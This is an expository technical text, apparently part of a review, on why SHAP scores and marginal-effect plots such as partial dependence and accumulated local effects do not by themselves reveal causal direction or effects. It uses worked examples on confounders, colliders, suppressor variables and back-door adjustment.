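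Suppose the flagpoles in a town average 6 metres tall, and someone trains a model to predict each pole's height from the length of its shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees. A 10-metre shadow gets a SHAP score of +4 metres. If the model instead predicts shadow length from height, a 10-metre pole gets the same score. The two charts differ only in which column the analyst chose to predict.

The asymmetry between the pole and its shadow appears when someone intervenes. Sawing 3 metres off the pole shortens the shadow by 3 metres. Shining a lamp on the end of the shadow also shortens it, but doesn't change the pole's height. This is why Sani and colleagues adopt Woodward's account, which tests for causes by intervention. They point out that associations lack this asymmetry. The shadow does explain why the *model* predicted a height of 10 metres, and SHAP correctly attributes the prediction to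 it.

### When the data do carry traces of direction

The second premise is only that different graphs *can* produce the same data. They don't always, and the direction can sometimes be inferred when variables are not normally distributed. For example, suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus 1 if a coin lands heads, or just X if it lands tails. The best prediction of Y from X is X + 0.5, which is off by half a point whatever the roll. When predicting X from Y, the errors depend on Y. If Y is 1, the roll was certainly 1, and if Y is 7, it was certainly 6, but for values in between the best prediction is off by half a point. An analyst who assumes that an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise can conclude that X acts on Y, because the errors are unrelated to the input only in that direction.

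SHAP does not use this clue, because the errors do not enter its calculation. For a roll of 6, the model predicts 6.5 and the average prediction is 4, so the score is 2.5. In the reverse model, the predictions bend a little at the ends, where Y is 1 or 7, and so do the SHAP scores. But a curved effect of Y on X could produce the same bend, so the scores still don't show which way the cause runs without the further assumption about noise.

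With three or more variables, the pattern of independences among them can also rule out some causal graphs. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show how much of this information is left in a Shapley value. They study importance scores for a whole model rather than for single predictions. The payoff for a set of variables is how well the best model restricted to that set predicts the target. Provided that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph and not an accidental cancellation, they prove that a variable is a direct cause or a direct effect of the target exactly when adding it improves the prediction whatever other variables the model already has. If any term in the variable's Shapley sum is zero, there is therefore no arrow between it and the target. But direct causes and direct effects both meet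 this condition, so the terms for a single target can reveal an arrow but not its direction. A positive Shapley value does not even show that an arrow exists, because the sum may include a zero term.

Dates are another clue. If the researchers record exercise in May and mood in June, the mood cannot have caused the exercise, which excludes graph (b). It does not exclude (c), because one event can come before another without causing it, as when a barometer falls before a storm. SHAP does not use the dates, so every score would stay the same if someone corrected the records to show that the mood came first.

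Data from an experiment can change the scores. If the researchers assigned exercise at random, they would remove the arrows into X. The correlation would remain 0.8 in (a) and fall to zero in (b) and (c). A model trained on the new data would predict 0.8x in (a) and 0 in the other two cases, so the SHAP score at x = 2 would be 1.6 in (a) and 0 in (b) and (c). These scores match the effect of the intervention in each case. The SHAP calculation is the same as before, so the information about direction comes from the randomization.

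*Central Dogma Transformer II* presents a neural network that predicts the effects of repressing single genes. The paper measures how strongly small changes in each gene's input value change the predictions. For five repressed genes left out of training, it compares these sensitivities with the measured responses of 2,361 genes and reports an average correlation of 0.82. This is good evidence that attributions can track the size of measured responses, but not that they can find a causal direction, because the experimenters chose which gene to repress and so knew where the change had started.

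### Causal methods that use attribution scores

Some researchers use attribution scores to infer causal networks, which seems to contradict the argument. Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, even derive SHAP from a causal definition. They want to know which transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, regulate a given gene. Their target Y is the activity of that gene, and their features are the levels of m transcription factors. For one factor, Xᵢ, they define the effect as the change in the mean of Y if someone set Xᵢ to its observed value instead of a baseline value while holding every other factor at its observed value:

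E[Y | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ, others = observed)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = baseline, others = observed)]

They do not know which of the other factors act on the gene, so they average the effect over all 2^(m−1) possibilities. A possibility in which k other factors act on the gene gets the weight 1 / (m · C(m − 1, k)). These are the Shapley weights, and with a suitable choice of baselines the average equals the marginal SHAP score.

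Dibaeinia and Sinha assume the direction at the start of this derivation, because Xᵢ acts on Y in every possibility. They leave the arrows among the factors open and allow a hidden cause that affects several factors, but they assume that no hidden cause affects both the factors and the gene. With exercise as the only feature, there is 2⁰ = 1 possibility, X → Y, and the estimated effect at x = 2 is 1.6. This is correct for graph (a). Graph (b) violates the assumption about the direction of the arrow, and graph (c) violates the assumption about hidden causes.

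Even when both assumptions hold, the score is an average over possibilities, and at most one of them is true. In the program with a steady job and low debt, the job's score of 15 points is the average of its effect if debt also affects repayment (20) and its effect if debt does not (10). If both affect repayment, the right answer by CIMLA's own definition is 20. The later journal version, *Interpretable AI for inference of causal molecular relationships from omics data* (Dibaeinia, Ojha and Sinha, 2025), says that SHAP estimates "an average of a causal quantity" under certain assumptions.

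CIMLA uses these scores to find regulation that differs between two groups, such as people with and without a disease. It trains one model per group, subtracts one model's SHAP scores from the other's, and takes the root mean square of the differences. Dibaeinia and Sinha tested it on 15 pairs of simulated gene networks. It was about as accurate as the best correlation-based methods when regulator levels were similar in the two groups, and much more accurate when they differed. The tests did not measure whether CIMLA could find the direction of regulation, because the researchers supplied the true list of regulators and CIMLA only had to find which genes each one regulated differently.

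In their study of Alzheimer's disease, Dibaeinia and Sinha again took the list of possible regulators from prior knowledge, using 1,289 known transcription factors as features and 2,652 genes linked to the disease as targets. Transcription factors regulate genes, so there are good grounds for drawing the arrows from factors to genes. The direction is less clear when both members of a pair are transcription factors, since either may regulate the other and CIMLA can use each to predict the other. If their levels follow a joint normal distribution, as exercise and mood did, the scores in the two directions are equal. Dibaeinia and Sinha also expected many of their links to be indirect, so they compared them with a published network that includes evidence of where the factors bind to DNA, and kept the 2,055 links that appeared in both.

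Renero, Maestre and Ochoa (2025), in *ReX*, set a harder task, which is to infer a whole causal graph without a list of possible causes. Their method works in stages:

1. Train models to predict each variable from all the others.
2. Compute SHAP scores, sort the features into groups by score and keep the highest group as candidate neighbours of the variable.
3. Repeat this on many samples of the data and keep the pairs that turn up often. The result is a graph without arrowheads.
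4. For each pair, predict each variable from the other and check in which direction the errors are independent of the input, as with the die and the coin.

Renero and colleagues use SHAP to propose the links, then infer their direction by assuming that the noise is independent and additive. This can work well, and on a standard set of protein measurements they report that about 95% of the links in the inferred graph were correct (a precision of 0.952).

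SHAP returns at the end, when the method combines graphs from two kinds of model and the arrows form a loop. To decide which arrow to reverse or remove, Renero and colleagues compute a "SHAP discrepancy". For an arrow from X to Y it is

δ = Σ (y − φ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where φ is the SHAP score of X in the model that predicts Y, and ȳ is the mean of Y. They take a low value as support for the arrow. For exercise and mood, φ is 0.8x, the squared gap between y and 0.8x averages 0.36, and the variance of Y is 1, so δ is 0.36. For the arrow from Y to X it is also 0.36. The test in step 4 fails as well, because with normal variables the errors are independent of the input in both directions. Renero and colleagues themselves caution against reading attributions as causal explanations.

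Other projects obtain the causal directions before they compute any scores. *Causal SHAP* (2025) first runs a causal discovery algorithm on the data and estimates the strength of each link. In a talk on causal Shapley values, Bucur (2025) described engineers who did something similar to predict the performance of a tunnel-boring machine. The scores then depend on the causal graph. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proves that its scores equal those of marginal SHAP if hidden common causes produce all the dependence among the features, and those of conditional SHAP if mutual interactions produce it. The analyst has to specify the source of the dependence because it cannot be inferred from the scores.

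In applied work, the causal assumption can be easy to miss. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* uses SHAP to name the causes of lung nodules. It trains three kinds of model on hidden sources inferred from clinical data and the same three kinds on the original variables, then calls the first set causal and the second associative. The learning algorithms are the same in both sets, so the causal label comes from the assumption that the hidden sources act on the nodules. *Hierarchical Regulatory Networks Reveal Conserved Drivers of Plant Drought Response* is more explicit about where its causal direction comes from. It used binding and genetic data to draw arrows from transcription factors to genes and ruled out the reverse. It used SHAP only to interpret its prediction models.

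Researchers can also gather evidence of causal direction after computing the attributions. The review *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* describes ProteinTalks, a project that used SHAP on protein measurements to identify the gene AKR1C3 as a possible contributor to drug resistance. Researchers then reduced the gene's activity in the laboratory, and the result supported the proposed role. They used SHAP to choose which gene to test, but they needed the experiment to show that the gene affects resistance.

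## How features with no causal effect receive high scores

A feature that has no effect on the target can still get a high score. A hidden cause may affect both the feature and the target, or the feature may be a proxy for others that do affect the target. It may also help the model predict more accurately from another feature. This is clearest in simulations, where the true effects are known, and SHAP's documentation includes a good example.

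### A hidden common cause

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, uses the example of a company that wants to predict which subscribers will renew. Scott Lundberg, one of the co-authors, helped introduce SHAP. Their code generates 10,000 customers with eight recorded features. Renewal depends partly on how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they run into, but the model isn't given these two variables. Dillon and colleagues train the model with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and then compute SHAP scores.

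The three features with the highest average scores are the discount, ad spending and the number of bugs reported. All three are misleading.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | SHAP pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Small and positive | Larger discounts lower the prediction |
| Ad spending | None | More spending raises the prediction |
| Bugs reported | None | More reports raise the prediction |
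| Economy | Positive | A better economy raises the prediction |

The errors for discounts and bug reports come from the customer's need for the product:

discount ← product need → renewal

bugs reported ← product need → renewal

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they also report a larger share of them. Each bug they encounter lowers the odds of renewal by just under 2%, and reporting it has no effect on renewal. But customers who report many bugs tend to need the product, and they usually renew.

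In the simulation, customers' need for the product can reverse the apparent effect of a discount. One extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, adds 7 × 0.18 = 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. Going from no discount to the largest possible one, 50%, adds only 7 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The sales force gives bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested, so a customer whose need is 0 gets 25% off on average, and one whose need is 1 gets 19%. The second customer's smaller discount barely lowers the odds of renewal, while their greater need more than triples them. The model therefore learns to associate smaller discounts with renewal.

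### A stand-in for other features

Advertising has a coefficient of exactly zero in the simulation. The company spends more on heavy users and on customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often for other reasons:

ad spending ← monthly usage → renewal

ad spending ← last upgrade → renewal

The data include both usage and the time since the last upgrade, so a model could predict renewal without ad spending. XGBoost uses ad spending anyway because the algorithm penalizes complicated models and tends to use one feature when it can replace two or three. The resulting predictions are reliable, but advertising gets the credit that belongs to usage and upgrades.

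Dillon and colleagues point out that this result looks plausible. A manager who sees that bug reports raise the predicted chance of renewal will suspect a mistake, but most managers would believe that advertising works, and the company might find out otherwise only after spending money on it.

### Double machine learning

An analyst can adjust for the confounders of ad spending because they are in the data. Dillon and colleagues use *double machine learning*, which estimates the effect of one feature after removing everything the confounders can predict.

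1. Train a model to predict ad spending, T, from the possible confounders. Call its prediction T̂.
2. Train another model to predict renewal, Y, from the same confounders. Call its prediction Ŷ.
3. Regress what is left of renewal, Y − Ŷ, on what is left of ad spending, T − T̂.

In the simplest case the last step gives the slope

θ = average of (T − T̂)(Y − Ŷ) / average of (T − T̂)²

In the simulation, ad spending is the customer's usage times a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, plus a fixed amount for a recent upgrade. If the first model learns this rule, only the random part of ad spending is left unexplained. If advertising worked, customers who drew 0.99 should renew slightly more often than those who drew 0.90.

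The method gives no evidence that advertising has an effect (P = 0.85). If advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 85% of the time. This does not prove that the effect is zero, and the estimate cannot be very precise because so little of the spending is random. But it removes the reason the SHAP chart seemed to give for buying more advertising.

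With the other seven features as controls, double machine learning estimates that discounts have a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Nobody recorded the customers' need for the product, so neither of the method's two models can fully remove its influence, and the part of the discount that the controls don't explain still reflects that need. Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomized experiment in such cases. If the company cannot assign something at random, it may be able to encourage it at random, for example by emailing randomly chosen customers to suggest that they try a new product feature.

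### Why the economy feature comes out right

The simulation draws the state of the regional economy at random, independently of every other cause of renewal. No confounder can distort its association with renewal, and no other feature carries the same information, so SHAP can't attribute its contribution to another feature. Its SHAP values therefore follow its true effect closely.

An analyst with real data can check whether a feature is independent of the other recorded features, but not whether it is independent of unrecorded variables. Dillon and colleagues say that features independent of both are uncommon outside experimental data. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) warns that attribution methods rely on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold.

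Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to control for a feature when in doubt. They argue that leaving out a confounder can make a nonexistent effect appear, while an unnecessary control tends to hide or split up a real one. Colliders, such as the car that will not start, are an exception, and a predictive model effectively controls for any collider among its inputs.

### Breakfast and diabetes

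Martin and Haufe's simulated patients have higher blood glucose if they have diabetes. They have also ignored their doctor's request to skip breakfast before the test, and the carbohydrates they ate raise the reading too:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10. What patients ate is independent of whether they have diabetes, and glucose is a collider:

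carbohydrates → glucose ← diabetes

Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 130 and ate 60 units of carbohydrates. The expected reading is 85 + 24 = 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the actual reading is 21 above the first value and 19 below the second. With this noise, the probability density of a deviation d is proportional to exp(−d²/200). The reading is therefore about 1.5 times as likely with diabetes as without, since exp((21² − 19²)/200) = e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

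By Bayes' rule, we multiply this ratio by the odds of diabetes before the test, 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The result is odds of 0.26, which is a probability of 0.21. The same calculation for a smaller and a larger breakfast gives very different answers:

| Carbohydrates | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
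| 20 | 93 | 133 | 898 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |

A big breakfast accounts for the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. After a small breakfast, diabetes is the likely explanation. An accurate model has to take this into account, and in log-odds the best possible one is

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates − 43.7

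This formula is linear, so each feature's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient times its difference from the mean. For the patient with a glucose of 130 who ate 20 units, breakfast gets −0.16 × (20 − 60) = +6.4 and glucose gets 0.4 × (130 − 115) = +6.0. Breakfast gets the highest score in this patient's explanation even though it has no causal effect on diabetes.

Conditional SHAP gives a similar result. For the probability of diabetes, it attributes 41 percentage points to breakfast carbohydrates and 44 to glucose. The carbohydrates add nothing when revealed first, because they are uninformative on their own, but add 82 points when revealed after glucose.

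Eating a larger breakfast would not change the model's output, though someone who read the negative coefficient as an effect might recommend large breakfasts to prevent diabetes. If the patient ate another 40 units of carbohydrate, glucose would rise by 16, which would add 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 to the log-odds, and the higher carbohydrate entry would subtract 0.16 × 40 = 6.4. The output changes only if someone alters the carbohydrate entry without changing the glucose entry.

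### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call carbohydrate intake in this example a *suppressor variable*. It does not predict the target by itself, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Brain researchers often interpret a model's weights as evidence about how the brain works. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) brought the problem to their attention in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which uses small examples to show that even a simple linear model can give a large weight to a feature that has no statistical relation to the target.

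*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a plausible example from medicine, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measurement. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model's diagnosis may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

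To test explanation methods, Wilming and colleagues generated images of two classes by adding a pattern that differed between the classes, a distracting pattern that did not, and noise, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They then trained linear models to classify the images. Most of the methods they tested, including SHAP and LIME, failed to separate the informative pixels from the suppressors, which contained the distracting pattern but not the class pattern.

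Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores exactly for a case with two features. The first feature is the target, which is −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear model is proportional to

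x₁ − (c s₁/s₂) x₂

Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and LIME all give the suppressor a nonzero score unless c is zero. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues warn that someone could conclude from such weights that the suppressor is twice as important as the informative feature.

However, this ratio depends on the units. A marginal SHAP score is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, and with these two features the suppressor's scores are always smaller on average than the informative feature's. A suppressor can still score highest in an individual case, as breakfast did.

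It is less clear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes suppressors as widespread in real data but gives examples rather than a count. The 2023 analysis does not assume that real suppressors are always completely unrelated to the target.

### Scoring features one at a time

Suppressors get credit because the model combines them with other features. An obvious remedy is to consider each feature alone and ask how much its value changes the expected target:

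E(Y | Xⱼ) − E(Y)

Breakfast now gets a score of zero, because the probability of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate. For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a related score, the covariance between a feature and the model's output. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates have a variance of 625 and a covariance of 250 with glucose, so their score is 0.4 × 250 − 0.16 × 625 = 0.

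*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, transforms the local weights from LIME or Kernel SHAP to reduce the influence of suppressors. On a benchmark with known answers, PatternLocal assigned less importance to irrelevant features than the other methods did.

Scoring features one at a time avoids errors from colliders but not from confounders. Customers who report bugs do renew more often, so bug reports would still get a positive score, and so would ad spending.

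The method also misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X₁ × X₂. The average of Y is 0 whether X₁ is −1 or 1, and the same is true of X₂, so each feature alone scores zero even though together they determine Y. Shapley values handle this case well. When both features are 1, each adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each gets 1/2. Martin and Haufe use this product to argue against scoring features one at a time, but they give the features the values 0 and 1. With those values the single-feature scores are 1/4 or −1/4, so the example works only with −1 and 1.

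The product is also a problem for Haufe and colleagues' standard for explanation methods, that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Neither X₁ nor X₂ is associated with Y, so a method that met this standard would give both zero, even if both cause Y. Martin and Haufe's own remedy, cc-Shapley, uses a causal graph to give breakfast no credit while still crediting both factors of the product.

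### Real causes with low scores

A real cause can also receive too little credit. In the subscriber simulation, a sales call has a small direct effect and an effect three times as large through the customer interaction it creates. The call also increases the customer's need for the product. Dillon and colleagues found that XGBoost gave most of the credit to interactions, so the SHAP scores understated the effect of sales calls. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, the scores came closer to the true effect. Double machine learning also understates the effect if the analyst controls for interactions, because this excludes the part of the effect that passes through them.

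A cause can even lose all its credit to its own consequences. Suppose a model predicts skidding from the other three variables in this chain:

rain → wet road → skidding → calls for tow trucks

On suitable scales, let skidding equal wetness plus noise with standard deviation 1, and let calls equal skidding plus noise with standard deviation 1/3. If all the noise terms are normal and independent, the best prediction of skidding is

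0.9 × calls + 0.1 × wetness

Rain has no weight in the model, so its marginal SHAP score is zero every day, although it makes the roads wet. Most of the credit goes to the calls, which come after the skidding and cannot cause it. Dropping the calls from the model raises the weight on wetness from 0.1 to 1, and dropping wetness as well gives rain all the credit. The effects of rain are the same in all three models, which differ only in their features.

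Ma and Tourani construct a case in which a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the target scores higher than every real cause. Three independent variables, A, B and C, affect both the target T and a bystander S:

T = A + B + C + noise

S = A + B + C + noise

The three causes and the noise terms each have a standard deviation of 2. Ma and Tourani measure importance by the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains, retraining the model for every subset of features. The Shapley values are 0.165 for each cause and 0.255 for the feature with no causal effect.

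These values are also a poor guide to which features a model needs. With all four features, the model explains 75% of the variance. Removing S, the feature with the highest value, leaves this unchanged, while removing any one of the causes lowers it to 62.5%. An analyst who kept only the three highest-scoring features would therefore drop one of the causes and keep S, which the model does not need.

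S has a high value only because of retraining, since it improves predictions only in models that lack some of the causes. A single linear model trained on all four features would predict A + B + C and give S zero weight, so marginal SHAP would give S a score of zero.

### Are the scores correct reports of what the model uses?

One reply to these examples is that the scores are right and only the causal reading is wrong. Ma and Tourani make a similar point when they write that learning algorithms in general are not guaranteed to capture causal relationships, so there is no reason to expect explanations of the resulting models to do so.

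This is a good defence of marginal SHAP because the renewal model's predictions do depend on the ad-spending field. Dillon and colleagues see no problem with such patterns when the aim is only to predict renewals.

If the company doubled its advertising because of the SHAP chart, ad spending would no longer indicate heavy use and recent upgrades the way it did in the training data. The model's predicted renewals could rise while actual renewals stayed the same.

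It is also not obvious what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which X₂ is independent of the target Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly, so its output is independent of X₂ even though X₂ has a weight of 1.

A hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, because it uses an association between sex and job performance. Or the weight may remove the influence of sex from another feature, which can make the model's output independent of sex. An auditor would probably treat these cases very differently, but a high score for sex is compatible with both.

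A common check on explanations cannot show whether a feature has a causal effect. Researchers remove or scramble a feature with a high score, and if the model's predictions get worse, they call the explanation faithful. Scrambling the breakfast entries would make the diabetes predictions worse whether or not breakfast really caused diabetes, so the explanation would pass in both cases.

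## Marginal-effect plots and what they average away

Scrambling a feature shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether the output rises or falls with it, or how steeply. To see that, analysts plot *marginal effects*, the changes in an outcome that go with small changes in one feature. (The word has nothing to do with marginal SHAP.)

### Four kinds of plot

An *individual conditional expectation curve* shows how a model's output for a single case changes as one input varies. For a loan applicant, the analyst runs the model with income set to 20, 30, 40 and so on, keeping every other input fixed, and connects the outputs. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) draws one such curve for every case in the data.

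A *partial dependence plot* shows the average of these curves. For feature j it is

PDⱼ(x) = E( f(x, X_rest) )

where X_rest stands for the other features and follows its overall distribution. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* puts the question in words: if everyone had this value of the feature, what would the model predict on average? The same quantity is the payoff v({j}) in marginal SHAP, so partial dependence is what SHAP computes when it reveals feature j first.

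Partial dependence pairs an income of 200 with the other entries of the poorest applicant, and the model may never have seen anyone like that. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* to avoid such extrapolation. This method moves the feature only a little, and only for people whose value is already close by:

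ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E( ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ) dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value up to x

In practice, a sum replaces the integral. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, cuts each feature's range into 20 intervals at its quantiles. For each case in an interval, it computes how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge and the case's other features stay the same. It averages these changes within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and centres the resulting curve.

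A *SHAP dependence plot* has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP score on the vertical axis. For a linear model, the marginal SHAP dots lie on a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. Readers often interpret the trend of the dots as a marginal effect, and researchers have tested this interpretation in simulations with known effects.

| Plot | What the other features do | What it averages over |
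|---|---|---|
| Individual curve | Stay at one case's values | Nothing |
| Partial dependence | Stay at each case's own values | All cases |
| Accumulated local effects | Stay at each case's own values | Cases already near that value of the feature |
| SHAP dependence | Some stay; others vary as in the data | All orders of revealing the features, separately for each dot |

### A product that looks like nothing

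Suppose a model computes f = x₁ × x₂ from two independent features, each with mean zero. The partial dependence on the first is

PD₁(x) = E(x × X₂) = x × E(X₂) = 0

The plot is flat, and so is the one for x₂, although the two features determine the output completely. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) proves more generally that if a model multiplies together one function per feature, each partial dependence curve is that feature's function times a constant proportional to the average product of the others. Both plots are flat here because that average is zero.

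The individual curves show the dependence on x₂. A case with x₂ = 3 gives a line with slope 3, and a case with x₂ = −3 gives a line with slope −3. The two cancel in the average. In a clinical example, *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT) treatment recommendation and outcome prediction* uses models to estimate a patient's probability of surgery. A stiff ankle may be a reason to lengthen the calf muscle, but how strong a reason may depend on the patient's age, which a partial dependence plot for the ankle does not show. The healthcare guide recommends drawing individual curves as well, or splitting the plot by a second feature.

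Accumulated local effects do no better than partial dependence on the product x₁x₂. The local slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages to zero, so the curve is flat. If the features instead follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, people with X₁ = z have an average X₂ of ρz, and the curve becomes ρx₁²/2 (up to a constant). The partial dependence stays flat. Neither curve shows that the effect of x₁ is positive for some people and negative for others.

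SHAP does count the interaction. In the earlier product example, it gives each feature half, or x₁x₂/2. For the case (2, 3), the output is 6 and the scores are 3 and 3. But the additive model 1.5x₁ + x₂ gives the same output and the same scores. Setting x₁ to zero would cut the output to 0 in the product model and to 3 in the additive one, and an analyst couldn't tell from the scores which to expect. On a SHAP dependence plot, the dots for the product model fan out instead of forming a line. The spread is a sign that some other feature matters, but the analyst still has to find out which.

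Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, object on causal grounds to SHAP's equal split of the interaction between X₁ and X₂. They compare two causal graphs and argue that the whole interaction belongs to X₁ in one and to X₂ in the other. SHAP splits it in half in both cases because it has no graph to use.

### Do these methods treat features as independent?

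Critics often say that partial dependence assumes independence, which can mean several things. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, mean that it treats the other features as independent of the one on the axis. This is a fair description of the averaging, which pairs every income with each applicant's other feature values. Those other features keep their correlations with one another.

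The averaging also does not assume that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues showed that it gives the model's average response to a changed input whether or not the features are correlated, although correlation can make some of the artificial inputs unrealistic. Accumulated local effects and conditional SHAP both use the correlations, so they do not assume independence either.

SHAP puts half of an x₁x₂ interaction into each feature's score, so critics would be wrong to say it ignores interactions. Partial dependence also includes interactions, but it averages them, which can make them cancel out.

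The criticism also suggests accounting for the correlations between features. That would help with strange inputs, but the plots still would not show what happens when someone changes a feature in the world.

### Exercise, weight and blood pressure

Suppose each weekly hour of exercise lowers blood pressure directly by 1 unit and also removes 4 kilograms of weight, and each kilogram raises blood pressure by 0.5:

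exercise → weight → blood pressure

exercise → blood pressure

One more hour changes blood pressure by −1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −3. Now suppose a model has learned the direct equation perfectly:

f = constant − 1 × exercise + 0.5 × weight

The model's partial dependence on exercise is a line with slope −1, and so are the individual curves, the accumulated local effects and the plot of marginal SHAP values. All four miss two thirds of the benefit of exercise because they hold weight fixed while exercise changes. Averaging is not the cause, since the model has no interactions. Unrealistic cases are not the cause either, since accumulated local effects use only realistic ones and have the same slope.

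If the analyst drops weight from the model, the best prediction from exercise alone has slope −3, and so does its partial dependence. Plotting the full model's average output among people who actually exercise x hours also gives a slope of −3. Apley criticizes this last plot for picking up the influence of correlated features. Here that influence is part of the effect of exercise. If heavy people exercised less because of their weight, that influence would be confounding, and −1 would be the right answer.

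### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence. If a model predicts as well as its features allow, f(x, z) equals E(Y | x, z), and its partial dependence is

PD(x) = Σ over z of E(Y | x, z) P(z)

This is the formula for *setting* a variable. In the automatic-payments example, a model given both enrolment and steady employment has a partial dependence of 85% with enrolment and 80% without it. These are the repayment rates the bank would see if it enrolled everybody or nobody.

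The formula gives the effect on the target if the other features meet Pearl's *back-door criterion*:

- The feature under study affects none of them.
- They block every back-door path, meaning every path between the feature and the target that begins with an arrow into the feature.

Exercise fails the first condition, because it changes weight. A hidden common cause of the feature and the target breaks the second. Adding a feature to the model does not always help, as one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs shows. It contains these two paths:

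X₁ ← X₄ → Y

X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y

Including X₄ blocks the upper path, where it is a confounder, but opens the lower one, where it is a collider. The model would also need X₃ or X₅ to block the lower path.

When the conditions are plausible, a partial dependence plot can correct a misleading association. Zhao and Hastie studied how often readers shared 39,797 news articles. Because publishers choose a title late, Zhao and Hastie treated the other recorded features as possible confounders. In the raw data, shares differed by up to 30% between titles with different emotional tone, while the partial dependence plot showed an effect of no more than 10%.

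Zhao and Hastie also used records of house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block all back-door paths, then drew partial dependence plots for three kinds of model. Prices seemed insensitive to nitrogen oxides until a concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution caused the drop or some confounding remained.

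Distance from the city's employment centres appears to affect housing prices in opposite directions, depending on whether the other features are held fixed. In the raw data, prices rise with distance, and Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect because the other features are unlikely to determine where an area lies. The individual curves from a random forest, which hold crime and the other features fixed, fall with distance, with most of the fall very close to the centres. People may pay more to live near their work, but pay even more to avoid the drawbacks of a city centre. An analyst who read the individual curves as the total effect would get the sign wrong.

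The result also depends on the model. The algorithms produced different trends for the effect of a car's acceleration on its fuel economy, so at least some of their plots must show the wrong trend even if the causal assumptions hold.

Accumulated local effects have a causal reading of their own. In *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024), the difference between the two values of a yes-or-no feature is

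E( f(1, X_rest) − f(0, X_rest) | X = 0 )

Statisticians use this formula for the *natural direct effect*, the effect of switching a feature on while its consequences stay as they would have been with the feature off. The formula can be interpreted this way only if nothing confounds the feature with those consequences. Interpreting it as an effect on the target also requires that nothing confound the target with the feature or its consequences.

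### When a response marks a direct cause

Cheng and colleagues ask when a model's response shows that a feature is a direct cause, not how large its effect is. For a yes-or-no feature, they set it to 0 and then to 1 in every case, hold the other features fixed, and average the change in the output. This average is the difference between the two points on the feature's partial dependence plot.

They assume that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, that no relevant variable is hidden, that no feature is an effect of the target, and that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph. They state that, under these assumptions, the average change is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the target. An analyst would not need to know which features cause which others. Biologists, for example, know that genes act on the proteins a cell makes without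 knowing how the genes act on one another.

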